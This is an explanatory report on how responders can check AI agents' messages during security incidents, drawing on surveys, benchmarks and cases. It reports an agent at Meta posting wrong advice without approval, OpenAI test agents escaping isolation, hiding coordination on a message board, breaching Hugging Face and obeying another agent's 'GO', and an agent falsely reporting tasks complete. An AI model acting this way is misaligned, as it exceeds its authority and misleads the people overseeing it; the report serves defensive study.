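# Trusting and checking messages from AI agents during security incident response

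## What do AI agents do and say during a security incident?

Incident response is the organised work of confirming, containing, removing and recovering from a security breach. Security teams now give part of that work to AI agents, which are language-model systems that can use tools, for example to query logs, send messages or change settings. An agent can alert the person on duty, start a response procedure and write the status updates that engineers, managers and other staff read during the breach. Other agents may also read those updates and act on them.

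People who receive messages from AI agents during a security incident have little time and usually incomplete evidence. If they act on a wrong or forged message, they may shut down a working service or give their passwords to an attacker, but waiting until they are certain lets a real intruder continue the attack. How much checking a message needs depends on when in the response it arrives, who receives it and what it contains.

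### From first signal to recovery

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) sets out the framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends, and is Revision 3 of its Special Publication 800-61. It defines an event as anything observable that involves computing equipment, such as a login attempt or a software update. An incident puts the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems at risk without lawful authority, or breaks the law or security policy, or is about to do either. Most events are harmless, and much of the early work is finding the few that are not.

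NIST's framework divides the response into three functions: Detect, Respond and Recover. During detection, monitoring tools collect telemetry (the logs and measurements that systems record about their own activity) and filter it down to an amount that people can read. Analysts study what remains, and the organisation declares an incident once the activity meets criteria it set beforehand. Responders then do a preliminary review of the incident report to verify that an incident has occurred and to estimate its severity and urgency. The procedure therefore already includes a check before the full response, regardless of who or what wrote the report.

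Analysts next reconstruct the sequence of events and check whether the intruder has reached other machines. Containment limits the intruder's reach, for example by isolating a machine or disabling an account. Eradication removes malware and closes the intruder's ways back in, and recovery restores normal service. These activities overlap. When NIST issued the previous revision in 2012, teams usually finished within a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months. Shifts change many times over that period, so responders depend heavily on written updates from one group to the next.

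Many people take part in responding to an incident. The on-call responder is the engineer on duty, often alone at first. Analysts, whom Nelson and colleagues call incident handlers, verify the incident and collect evidence. The incident commander directs the response and assigns tasks. In Google's *Incident Response*, the commander works with an operations lead and a communications lead. Lawyers advise on legal duties and possible lawsuits, and public affairs staff deal with the media. The owners of the affected systems often know best what to restore first. Senior leadership may keep the decision on high-impact steps, such as shutting down a critical service. NIST expects an organisation's policy to name the roles that may disconnect or shut down equipment.

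### Severity levels and pages

A severity level is a short label that determines how many people are brought into an incident and how quickly. A page is an urgent automated call that the person on duty must acknowledge. PagerDuty, which sells on-call alerting software, gives a typical severity scale in *Severity Levels*.

| Level | Typical situation | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| SEV-1 | Critical failure for a large number of customers, or a flaw that exposes customer data | Page to the incident commander; notice to internal stakeholders and the public |
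| SEV-2 | Critical fault that stops many customers from using the product | Major incident response |
| SEV-3 | Partial loss of function, or a fault likely to grow into a SEV-2 | High-urgency page to the team that runs the service |
| SEV-4 | Minor fault that does not stop customers from using the product | Low-urgency page to the same team |
| SEV-5 | Cosmetic fault | Ticket, with no page |

In an example configuration from PagerDuty's *Incident Severity Classification*, a SEV-1 incident triggers automated phone calls to the on-call engineer, that engineer's manager and the incident commander, and a notice to executives.

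PagerDuty tells staff who are unsure between two severity levels to choose the higher one and leave the argument for the review afterwards. It also allows responders to take riskier steps at higher severity. Both rules are sensible in a real emergency, but together they let an agent that wrongly marks an alert SEV-1 wake several people and make drastic action look more acceptable to them.

### Fixed rules and agents

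Incident response was automated before language models existed. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) describes the established form, known as security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR). A SOAR platform applies playbooks, response procedures that people have written and approved in advance. When a specified event occurs, the platform carries out the matching steps, such as quarantining a machine, blocking network traffic or revoking a credential. Even without an AI agent, a badly configured platform may do harm by treating ordinary user behaviour as an attack and isolating the systems involved.

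*LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which an agent observes the current state, selects an action, executes it and reasons over the result before selecting another. Nobody has to write out the whole sequence beforehand. Nie and colleagues examined 100 peer-reviewed papers and found that the agents could act but did not yet have bounded authority or auditable behaviour.

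Commercial products mix the two approaches. Palo Alto Networks' *Agentic Response (Preview)* recommends standard playbooks for complex, highly predictable procedures and agents for shorter, less predictable ones. In one use case, the agent investigates a cloud misconfiguration and then chooses which pre-approved playbook to run. The agent works without supervision until it reaches an action the customer has marked as sensitive, then pauses for a person to approve or decline it.

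A fixed rule can fill in a template, so an engineer who knows the rule knows exactly what "host isolated" means. An agent writes new text each time and may combine what it observed, what it inferred and what it recommends in one fluent paragraph, so the reader has to separate them.

### What ServiceNow's agents do

ServiceNow, whose software large organisations use to track IT work, publishes unusually specific descriptions of its agents. ServiceNow's *Security incident resolution AI agent* (2026) belongs to a product for operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The agent works in this order:

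1. It fetches the incident record and the resolution plan, and stops if someone has already closed or resolved the incident.
2. It summarises the current state, including any steps already complete, and shows the summary to the user.
3. It presents the plan and revises it until the user approves.
4. It executes the approved steps in order and passes those it cannot perform to other agents.
5. It ends only when the user confirms that nothing more is necessary.

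In the related product for ordinary IT systems, the agent bases its plan on the incident details, existing procedures, knowledge articles and similar past incidents, according to ServiceNow's *Combined Now Assist for Security Incident Response (SIR) release notes*. An out-of-date procedure or a misleading past incident can therefore affect the plan the user sees.

ServiceNow's *Security incident activities handling AI agent* (2026) describes a companion agent that handles records and email. The user approves the text of a new record before the agent creates it. The user also confirms an email's recipients and reviews its subject and body before the agent sends it. When the user requests a change of state, the agent makes the update and the workflow lists no further step. This difference matters because colleagues who see an incident move to "contained" or "closed" will take the label as a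 report and may stop working on the incident.

Another agent fills in the handover report for the next shift, according to ServiceNow's *Using AI agentic workflows in Now Assist for Security Incident Response* (2025). Staff who were asleep during the incident may know about it mainly from that report. The terms in ServiceNow's *Now Assist for Security Incident Response* require customers to validate AI-generated content and not to rely on it alone for critical decisions.

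ServiceNow's *Security Incident Response Packages* offers human-supervised resolution in one tier and autonomous resolution in the next. In August, ServiceNow (2026) announced an agent, due in December 2026, that builds and carries out response plans for complex incidents, including containment, and refers only high-risk decisions to analysts. Computer Weekly's *ServiceNow Knowledge 2026* (2026) reported in May that the company's chief executive, Bill McDermott, described agents that flag a possible breach, offer the user a "kill switch", write the reports and run communications to staff. All of these descriptions come from the vendor, and they give no error rates.

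### How many teams use AI, and how often it misleads them

*2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports on a survey of 536 IT and security professionals by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation. The share of respondents who actively use AI in their security strategy rose from 50% in 2025 to 78% in 2026. Among those users, 27% called their deployment mature and 7% called it fully autonomous. Forty per cent of respondents said their teams use generative AI to write incident reports.

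Sixty-three per cent of respondents reported significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats, up from 45% a year earlier. They mentioned false positives (harmless activity that a tool reports as an attack), failures to detect new threats, and confident statements that turned out to be wrong. About two-thirds said that an AI security tool had led their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year, and 9% said it had happened more than twenty times. Dave Shackleford, a SANS instructor, attributes the rise in reported shortcomings to teams using AI widely enough to see its faults, rather than to worse AI.

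Every respondent to the SANS Institute (2026) survey worked for an organisation that already used AI or planned to, and the survey covers chat assistants as well as agents. It gives counts of misdirection but no total number of outputs, so readers cannot calculate an error rate. The report lists fourteen sponsors, including Google and Microsoft.

Other surveys give quite different levels of adoption. *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reported in October that only 25% of security teams had actively deployed AI, according to the security company Flashpoint. Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows* put the figure at 74% for agents alone, based on a poll of 534 security and IT leaders by the startup Strike48. In that poll, 47% of teams had people execute or pre-approve actions, 23% let agents act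 within defined boundaries and 30% allowed high or full autonomy. The exact level of adoption is uncertain, but messages from agents are no longer unusual in security teams.

Trust also varies by task. In the SANS survey, 49% of respondents were confident in AI to classify threats without human review, but only 30% trusted it to confirm that a threat was real. In Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks*, Bromiley advises verifying "in proportion to what being wrong costs you". An error in one sentence of a message can do more harm than an error in another.

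### One message, four kinds of content

In a hypothetical incident, an AI agent posts at 02:10 on a Saturday that an intruder has an administrator credential for the servers that process a company's payments. The agent says it has isolated one laptop, asks the on-call engineer to shut down the servers, and tells all staff to reset their passwords through a link.

The statement about the credential is a *claim about the attack*. Its truth does not depend on who makes it, and responders have to settle it with evidence, such as the sign-in records for the administrator account or a phone call to the administrator who normally uses it. Such evidence corroborates the claim only if it does not depend on the agent or its data, so a second summary of the same log would add very little.

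With the laptop, the agent gives a *report of what it has done*. The engineer should check whether the laptop can still reach the network. A record that the agent issued the command is weaker evidence, because commands can fail. Nelson and colleagues recommend that teams track the status of each assigned action and validate the status of every ongoing incident. This matters because people stop working on a task they believe is complete. Even an accurate report can make the engineer too confident, since isolating a laptop doesn't stop an intruder from using a credential they have already copied.

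Asking the engineer to shut down the cluster is a *request for action*, which is neither true nor false. The engineer has to consider whether the step fits the threat, what it would disrupt, whether anyone could reverse it and who has the authority to order it. Even if the agent's claim about the intrusion is right, its request could be wrong, since revoking the credential might stop the intruder without stopping payments. In a company that reserves such decisions for its leadership, an engineer who has confirmed the intrusion would still need a leader's approval.

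The password reset is an *instruction to staff* who cannot see the logs and are used to doing what the security team tells them. They need to know that an authorised person issued it and that the link leads to the company's real reset page, because an attacker could send much the same text to collect passwords. A mistake here would be harder to undo than shutting down a cluster, which engineers can restart, because they cannot recall passwords that employees have typed into a false page. Staff can avoid the link by opening the usual reset page themselves.

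Authentication, which means establishing who or what sent a message, answers only part of this. If the engineer confirms that the post came from the company's own agent, that rules out an outsider posting under the agent's name, but the agent may still have misread a log, or an intruder may have tampered with the data it read. A warning from a stranger can also be accurate, and Nelson and colleagues tell organisations to take reports from outside parties seriously. The sender's identity matters more for the shutdown and the password reset, because only particular roles have the right to order them. Even there, a genuine agent has only the authority the company has given it, and an authorised order can still be based on a false claim.

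## What has happened when messages were wrongly believed or wrongly ignored?

People have acted on false messages and ignored true ones. AI agents wrote or received some of the messages described here. The older ones came from people or ordinary software, but their recipients also had to decide whether to believe them, often on similar evidence.

### Wrong advice from an agent at Meta

In March 2026 a Meta employee asked a technical question on an internal forum. An engineer asked an in-house AI agent to analyse the question, and the agent posted an inaccurate answer on the forum without the engineer's approval, according to The Information, which saw Meta's incident report and internal messages.

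The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that the post was labelled as AI-generated, but another employee followed its advice anyway. For almost two hours, employees could see sensitive company and user data they were not authorised to view. Meta rated the incident SEV1, the second-highest level on its scale. The company said that nobody had misused user data and that it had no evidence of anyone exploiting the access.

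In The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton said that a footer identified the agent as a bot and that the employee's own reply in the thread showed they knew this. Clayton added that the agent had only answered a question, and that the exposure would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the answer had known better or made other checks.

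Meta is right that a colleague could have posted the same bad advice, and that a person made the change that exposed the data. But the footer showed only who wrote the answer. That gave readers a reason to check the advice but no way to check it, and Clayton did not say which checks would have worked. Trying the change on a test system and asking the data's owner about it are obvious candidates. None of the published accounts describes the question or the answer, so outsiders cannot tell how easy the error was to spot.

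By posting without approval, the agent also removed the engineer's chance to read the answer before anyone else could follow it. It is unknown whether the engineer would have noticed the mistake, or whether they meant to post the answer themselves. Nobody involved was responding to a breach at the time. During a live attack, the employee would probably have had less time to test the advice.

### Hawaii's false missile alert

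On the morning of 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a false emergency alert about an incoming ballistic missile. It told people to take shelter immediately and said that this was not a drill. The US Federal Communications Commission traced the alert to an unannounced exercise that the state's emergency management agency held during a shift change.

In the exercise, a supervisor posing as the US military's Pacific Command played a recorded warning to the officers on duty. The recording began and ended with the word "exercise" but also included the sentence "This is not a drill". One officer later said they had missed the word "exercise" and believed the attack was real. Others in the room understood it was a drill, so the officer could have checked by asking them.

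The alerting software required the officer to confirm the alert before sending it, and the officer did. A confirmation prompt can catch an accidental click, but it does little against a sincere mistake, because the person confirming is the one who is mistaken. The agency let one officer send a statewide alert alone and began requiring two people only after the incident.

Hawaii residents had no quick way to check the false missile alert they received through the official warning system in January 2018. State officials confirmed with Pacific Command within minutes that nobody had launched a missile, but the correction reached phones only 38 minutes after the alert. The state's emergency management agency had not prepared a message for withdrawing a false alarm. Meanwhile, families hid in bathtubs and storm drains. The agency later dismissed the officer who sent the alert, and the agency's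 head resigned.

### False warnings from a real FBI address

In November 2021, many network administrators received an urgent email from the FBI's own mail server warning that an attacker was inside their systems. The warning was false, and it named a real security researcher as the culprit. An outsider had sent it by abusing a misconfigured FBI web portal. Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks junk email, estimated that the message reached at least 100,000 mailboxes.

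These emails passed the usual technical check because they came from a server that the sender's domain authorised. Administrators who wanted to test the claim had to look for signs of an intruder in their own logs, or call the FBI on a number they already had. The emails gave no name or number to contact, which was one reason for suspicion.

Some recipients called the FBI, and Spamhaus published a warning. The FBI took the affected equipment offline, told people to disregard the emails and said that the outsider had not reached any data on its network. Nobody has published how many hours administrators spent searching for the nonexistent intruder. The harm could have been greater if the email had asked for something specific, such as a payment or a firewall change, because recipients had good technical reasons to believe the FBI had sent it.

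### An intruder's announcement at Uber

On 15 September 2022, an intruder messaged staff at the ride-hailing company Uber from a worker's account on Slack, the company's chat system. The intruder identified themselves as a hacker, said that Uber had suffered a breach, and listed internal databases they claimed to have reached. The breach was real, but many of the people who saw the message took it for a joke and replied with emoji and animated pictures.

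Readers could have called the account's owner or forwarded the message to the security team, who could have compared the list of databases with the access logs. Either step would have taken a few minutes. Uber told staff to stop using Slack and took several internal tools offline. One employee said people kept joking in the channel after that instruction.

Uber later said that the intruder had downloaded some Slack messages and information from a tool that its finance team used for invoices. It is unclear how much of this happened because staff responded to the announcement with jokes. The security team may already have been working on the intrusion, in which case the staff's reaction delayed nothing. Even so, the staff were wrong to judge the claim by its tone. Such an announcement is implausible as an office message, but the company's own logs contained the evidence needed to test it.

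### A true alert at OpenAI

OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym in the summer of 2026 to measure whether its models could find and exploit software flaws. On 27 June, a monitoring tool warned of a port sweep, a systematic search for network services that accept connections, inside the company's research environment. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how responders traced the sweep to agents taking the test. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they were leaving messages for one another on an internal software server and using it to reach further into the network.

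The responders had therefore confirmed the alert. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the evaluation did not have to stop, and it continued.

OpenAI has not published the reasons for that advice. A test that asks agents to attack software sets off security tools even when nothing is wrong, so the staff may have taken the sweep for normal activity. That would not explain why they accepted the improvised message board, which was not part of the test. A month earlier, another team had seen an agent use such a board and agents reach the internet without permission. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the next alert, in July, did not know about the board or understand why the messages mattered.

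OpenAI's two accounts give this sequence of warnings:

| Date (2026) | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees message board activity and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handle the July alert do not know of the board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reports a port sweep | Responders find the cause; on-call staff advise that the run can continue |
| 5 July | An alert follows the failure of the software server | Responders take the server offline, revoke credentials and rebuild it; evaluations resume on 7 July |
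| 16 July | Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announces an intrusion | OpenAI asks the next day, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool reports unusual activity involving server accounts | Responders begin stopping the runs about five and a half hours later |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Stopping the June run would not have prevented this by itself, because the agents responsible came from evaluations that OpenAI started after the server rebuild. A pause would have helped if OpenAI had used it to find out what the agents were doing and to change the test environment. Responders acted quickly on 5 July, but they repaired only the problem they had recognised. Rebuilding the server happened to erase the message board, and agents had set up another by 8 July.

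Delay also caused harm on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began to stop the runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own computing clusters. The company later rebuilt that cluster and paused some of its model training.

In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), the security specialist Jake Williams calls OpenAI negligent for not adding monitoring to catch further attempts when it knew its agents were exploiting the server. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, and wrote in a blog post published the same day that they "should" have. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings. On 27 June, OpenAI failed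 to act on the warning but did not miss it. The tool detected the activity and people correctly identified its source, but they made a poor decision about what to do.

The distinction affects which remedy would have worked. OpenAI says its current monitoring, which examines the agents' recorded reasoning, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. The company did not run such monitoring on these evaluations at the time. Its estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved its monitors after the event using what it learned from the investigation. An earlier page would have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the run. OpenAI has since changed its instructions to responders, including a rule to pause serious cases that they cannot rule out within 30 minutes, and is drawing up a protocol for escalating them.

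### Alerts without a page at Hugging Face

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort security telemetry, and a combination of signals from that system revealed the intrusion, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). But the company had difficulty getting the warning to a person.

A SANS training page gives the clearest account of this, drawing on the affected company's debrief for security leaders. It says that the alerts arrived at the wrong severity over a weekend and that nobody on call was paged. The page does not name the company, but it directs readers to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026). Hugging Face's disclosure does not describe the failure as directly, but it says the company has changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which fits the SANS account.

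Rob T. Lee, a co-author of the post-mortem, writes for the SANS Institute that the agents' first probes each fell below the threshold for escalation. A person who saw them together might have recognised a pattern. No source says whether the language model or a fixed rule assigned the severity, so the case does not show that an AI system misjudged the threat.

As far as the published accounts show, no responder at Hugging Face decided to ignore these alerts. The severity label kept the system from waking anyone, so nobody looked at them. OpenAI found that the agents took less than 13 hours, between Saturday afternoon and early Sunday, to go from running code on one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also fell on weekends, but the company has not said whether staffing affected its response.

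Hugging Face contained the intrusion and disclosed it before anyone knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise* reports that the company's staff replaced every credential and rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure. The agents had left behind test code that looked like malicious software, and responders rebuilt machines where they could not tell the two apart. Several commercial AI models also refused to analyse the attack data for them. Hugging Face says that the agents took no user data. Nobody has published the time of the first alert, so it is impossible to say how much of the damage paging someone promptly would have prevented.

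The two companies identified the cause by comparing evidence. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials and that the name of OpenAI's server had appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. The companies had collected their evidence separately, so each set corroborated the other. The match came four days after Hugging Face had publicly described an attack by autonomous AI agents.

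### An agent that accepted another agent's "GO"

During the same intrusion, one of OpenAI's agents treated a message from another agent as permission. The first agent was preparing to run code on Hugging Face's systems, but paused after noting in its reasoning that the task covered only the test target and that it should not cause unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. The other agent then posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. According to OpenAI, the first agent described this in its reasoning as authorisation and continued.

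The agent could not have relied on the name attached to the message. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) quotes another agent's observation that the board had no authentication and that anyone could post under any name. The three researchers, who examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices, found that some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically on 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another. Such a signature lets a reader confirm that two messages came from the holder of the same key. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of that day. One agent still seems to have acted on a signed message without verifying the signature.

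OpenAI does not say when the "GO" message appeared, so it may have come before the signatures. Even a valid signature would not have made the order legitimate, because the second agent had no authority over Hugging Face's systems. Comparing the order with the original task was the relevant check, and the first agent had already done this correctly before it changed course.

Some other agents on the board declined to take part in the attack. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, invited objections, and dropped the idea when another agent refused consent. That outcome was better, but it too depended on a message from a peer. The same deference could lead an agent to drop a sound objection when another agent says "GO".

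The harm from this one message cannot be separated from the harm from the whole intrusion. OpenAI selected the example from a very large set of records, and an agent's written reasoning may not fully explain its behaviour. OpenAI concluded that its agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents, and it is now training them to distrust unauthorised instructions. These agents were carrying out an attack, but an agent responding to one could make the same error if another agent told it that somebody had approved a shutdown.

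### What case reports can show

A case report can show that a failure is possible and how it happened. One well-documented case is enough to refute a general assurance, such as the claim that people will check a message if it has an AI label. A detailed timeline can also show who had the necessary information at the time. Outsiders know only from OpenAI's timeline that one of the company's teams had seen the agents' message board in May.

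Like the survey counts of misleading AI output, these reports don't include the total number of messages, so a failure rate can't be calculated from them. For example, the public record is compatible with OpenAI's on-call staff having let evaluations continue after 20 alerts in June, or after 2,000. If they were wrong once, their error rate would be 5% in the first case and 0.05% in the second. With 2,000 alerts, stopping the run each time might have made the evaluations impossible.

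The missing cases also differ from the published ones. An employee who follows bad advice and breaks nothing has little reason to report it, and a false alarm that a responder dismisses in a minute leaves only a closed ticket. People who write about the damaging cases know how they ended, which makes the early warnings look clearer than they were. Many of these writers also have a stake in how the cases are described. Meta and OpenAI were describing their own failures, while IANS sells security advice and SANS sells training. The OpenAI alerts, the Hugging Face alerts and the "GO" message all come from one chain of events, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence.

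Even the practical lessons conflict. What happened at Meta and in Hawaii is a reason for staff to check more before they act, while what happened at OpenAI and Hugging Face is a reason to act sooner. To decide how much checking a given kind of message needs, a manager has to know how often such messages are wrong. Researchers can measure this by giving agents incidents in which the facts are already known and comparing the agents' reports with those facts.

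## How accurate are agents' incident reports and status updates?

In tests on incidents with known facts, agents' error rates vary widely by task. In one 2026 benchmark, the best model correctly answered an average of 82% of the questions about each incident, but it got every answer right in only 8 of 25 incidents. In another, simple agents dismissed at least 40% of the alerts that a real attack had caused, while a better-designed agent running the same model dismissed 3%. Nobody tampered with the evidence in these tests, but an attacker can deliberately cause the same kinds of error by planting text in the logs.

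### Five errors in one status update

Suppose that the agent in the earlier payments example posts a follow-up at 02:40:

> This is a SEV-3 incident. The intruder got in through a phishing email and is using one administrator account from one laptop. The agent has isolated the laptop and disabled the account. Payments are running normally.

| Error | Statement in the update | Actual situation | Likely effect on the responder |
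|---|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | The intruder used a phishing email | No log shows such an email | Searches mailboxes while the real way in stays open |
| Omission | Mentions one laptop | A second laptop has used the same account | Leaves the second laptop connected |
| Wrong severity | SEV-3 | The intruder can reach customers' payment data, which fits SEV-1 | Does not wake the incident commander |
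| Outdated statement | Payments are running normally | This was true at 02:20, but payments failed at 02:35 | Tells customers that the service works |
| False report of completion | The agent has disabled the account | The command returned an error | Stops working on an account the intruder is still using |

The on-call engineer can check the statements about the account and the payments by looking at both systems. Asking for the phishing email's sender and arrival time would reveal that the agent invented it, since a real email would have both. Nothing in the update would lead the engineer to the second laptop. The wrong severity may result from the other errors, since an agent that overlooks a machine will also underestimate how far the intruder has got.

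### Wrong and missing facts

In interviews for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), one practitioner said analysts spend a lot of time filling in report templates and summarising alerts. Some of the teams had tried using language models for this work.

In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) tested AI-written incident summaries with 18 security analysts and 50 real incidents. Models working alone left out critical details in 35% of cases and included factual errors in 42%. Some summaries may have had both faults, so between 42% and 77% had at least one.

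In a study from August 2025, analysts who wrote summaries with a model needed less effort, and their summaries were more readable and consistent. Such summaries can still be inaccurate. An analyst who knows the incident can correct errors in a draft, but a reader who was asleep during it sees only the well-written summary. The models in the study are older than those in use now.

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models and found that newer ones were better at working out what happened. Its benchmark, SIABench, gives an agent the evidence from 25 training exercises, such as recordings of network traffic and copies of a computer's memory. The agent runs forensic tools, summarises their output and decides what to examine next. Across the exercises, it has to answer 229 questions, such as whether anyone scanned the network for open ports and,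 if so, from which address.

| Model | Average share of questions correct per incident | Incidents with every answer correct | Questions answered wrongly | Questions left unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.9% | 3 of 25 | 19.2% | 26.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71.0% | 4 of 25 | 23.6% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5 | 80.7% | 5 of 25 | 14.9% | 4.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81.7% | 8 of 25 | 11.5% | 6.8% |

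GPT-5 fails much less often than GPT-4o, but when it does, a responder is less likely to be able to tell. Wrong answers made up 77% of GPT-5's failures, compared with 42% of GPT-4o's, and a wrong answer looks like any other finding. When an agent leaves a question unanswered, the responder knows to look into it.

Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 82% of questions correctly and completed 8 of the 25 incidents without a mistake. If its errors fell at random, it would have completed only about 4, so they tend to cluster. This is partly because some exercises are harder, and on the hardest memory-analysis exercise it answered only a third of the questions correctly. Early mistakes also carry over, since an agent that fails to extract a malicious file from a network recording cannot answer later questions about that file. Several statements in a report may therefore agree because they rest on the same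 mistake.

The exercises come from public training sites with published solutions, which the models may have seen. Jajodia and colleagues reworded the questions and renamed the files to reduce this risk. They also tested GPT-5 on four exercises published after its training data ended, and it answered 17 of 20 questions correctly. GPT-5 refused some of the main tasks until the researchers bypassed its safeguards, so a team that leaves the safeguards in place might get less help than the scores suggest. Both leading models date from 2025, though, and current ones would probably do better.

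### Real attacks dismissed as harmless

Closing an alert about a real attack is the severity error with the worst consequences, because nobody may look at the alert again. SIABench includes 135 alerts, 55 of them from real attacks. GPT-5 recognised 52 of the 55 attacks and all 80 false alarms. Claude 4.5 Sonnet recognised 54 attacks but treated seven false alarms as real.

Each of those alerts came with a short recording of the relevant network traffic, but in practice an agent usually has to find the evidence itself. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying four days of recorded company telemetry through a working log-search system. The researchers gave agents 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from an attack, and let them decide what to search for.

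The study compared five common ways of organising an agent, all using GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The simplest agent made up to three searches and then decided. Another searched step by step, a third took a majority vote among three separate investigations, and the other two reviewed their own conclusions. The simplest agent did best overall but still dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts, while the worst dismissed 70.2%.

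Overall accuracy hides this problem because most alerts are harmless. An agent that called every alert harmless would be right 82% of the time. The simplest agent was right about 93% of the time, even though it missed two in five attack alerts.

Many of the missed attacks followed searches that found nothing. When none of its searches returned a record, the step-by-step agent dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. But a search can miss evidence of an attack because it covers too short a period or uses the wrong name. A status update that reads "no sign of further intrusion" could be based on a single empty search.

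Asking agents to check their own work made their decisions less accurate. One agent corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong, and the other corrected 25 but changed 132 right ones to wrong. When the first agent reversed a decision, it had usually retrieved no new evidence and was only reinterpreting what it had already read.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA, which works as follows:

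1. A model in the role of Strategist requests searches and proposes a verdict, citing the evidence for it.
2. An ordinary program runs the searches. It records separately whether each one found something, found nothing or failed to run.
3. A second model role, the Adversary, challenges the verdict. It sees the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning.
4. A third, the Judge, decides or asks for another round of searches. To dismiss an alert, it needs positive evidence that the activity was harmless or a sufficiently complete search.

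AIDA missed 3.1% of attack alerts and passed 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, which is close to the true share of attacks. It cost about 11 cents per alert.

The debate between the roles probably explains little of the fall in missed attacks. In the main test, the Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, always to dismiss a false alarm. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the Strategist alone caught 50, the same number as the full system, and processed less than a fifth as much text. The reviewers reduced false alarms from five to one. Most of the improvement seems to come from how the Strategist investigates, including the rule that a search that finds nothing leaves the question open unless it establishes a harmless explanation.

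The test covers a narrow range of attacks. Two kinds of website scanning produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts, and AIDA missed all three alerts about another kind of scan. In a second scenario with more varied attacks, AIDA caught 19 of 20. It performed as well on Qwen3.5 9B, a small newer model, as on GPT-4.1. On another, Gemma4 31B, it caught every attack but raised many more false alarms. The researchers did not run the five simpler agents on newer models, so the 40% figure applies only to GPT-4.1.

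### Reports of success that the system contradicts

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that reported finishing a task when the state of the system contradicted the report. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make a handful of agents fail. The agents had email accounts, a chat server and control of their own virtual machines. The three cases below involve one agent, Ash, which ran on Kimi K2.5.

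A researcher asked Ash, an AI agent, to delete an email containing a made-up password. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so after the researcher approved a more drastic step, it wiped the email setup on its own machine. It then reported that the password was gone. Ash's owner opened the mailbox on the provider's website and found the message still there. An agent responding to a breach could make the same mistake by removing an account from one machine while it still worked everywhere else.

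In another case, a researcher complained that Ash had named them in a public post. Pressed to do more than edit the post, Ash removed all the researchers' names from its stored memory and said "the record is gone". This was true only of the stored files, because the current conversation still contained the names. A responder who reads "credential removed" likewise needs to know where it was removed from, since copies may remain elsewhere.

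Ash also reported "Setup Complete!" after a researcher asked it to monitor a file. The setup worked, but the report didn't mention that the two background programs Ash had started would run forever, which nobody had asked for. A temporary firewall rule or extra logging could likewise stay in place after an incident because the agent's report left it out.

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures happen, and did not estimate how often. Their agents ran on early, unreliable software with few restrictions, and the researchers put them under pressure. Still, the agents produced the false reports of success themselves.

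Even an accurate report of success becomes outdated if an intruder regains access ten minutes later. There is much less evidence about this error because benchmarks such as SIABench give agents a fixed set of recordings, while a live incident changes as the agent writes. Putting the time of the last check next to each statement would at least show readers how old the information is.

### Tying each statement to evidence

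One way to reduce invented facts is to compare every sentence with structured evidence before anyone reads it. Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert (2026), in *DeepFaith*, describe a system that does this for attacks that unfold in several stages:

1. A separate detection system turns telemetry into a map of which programs opened which files and connections. It estimates the stage of the attack and chooses a defensive action.
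2. An explanation tool selects the events and times that mattered most, and the reason for the action.
3. DeepFaith converts all this into short text fields covering the stage, the times, the events and the action.
4. It gives the fields to a language model with an instruction to report only what they support. It also includes the detection system's confidence, so that the model can word uncertain findings cautiously.
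5. The model writes a summary, a timeline and an explanation of the action.
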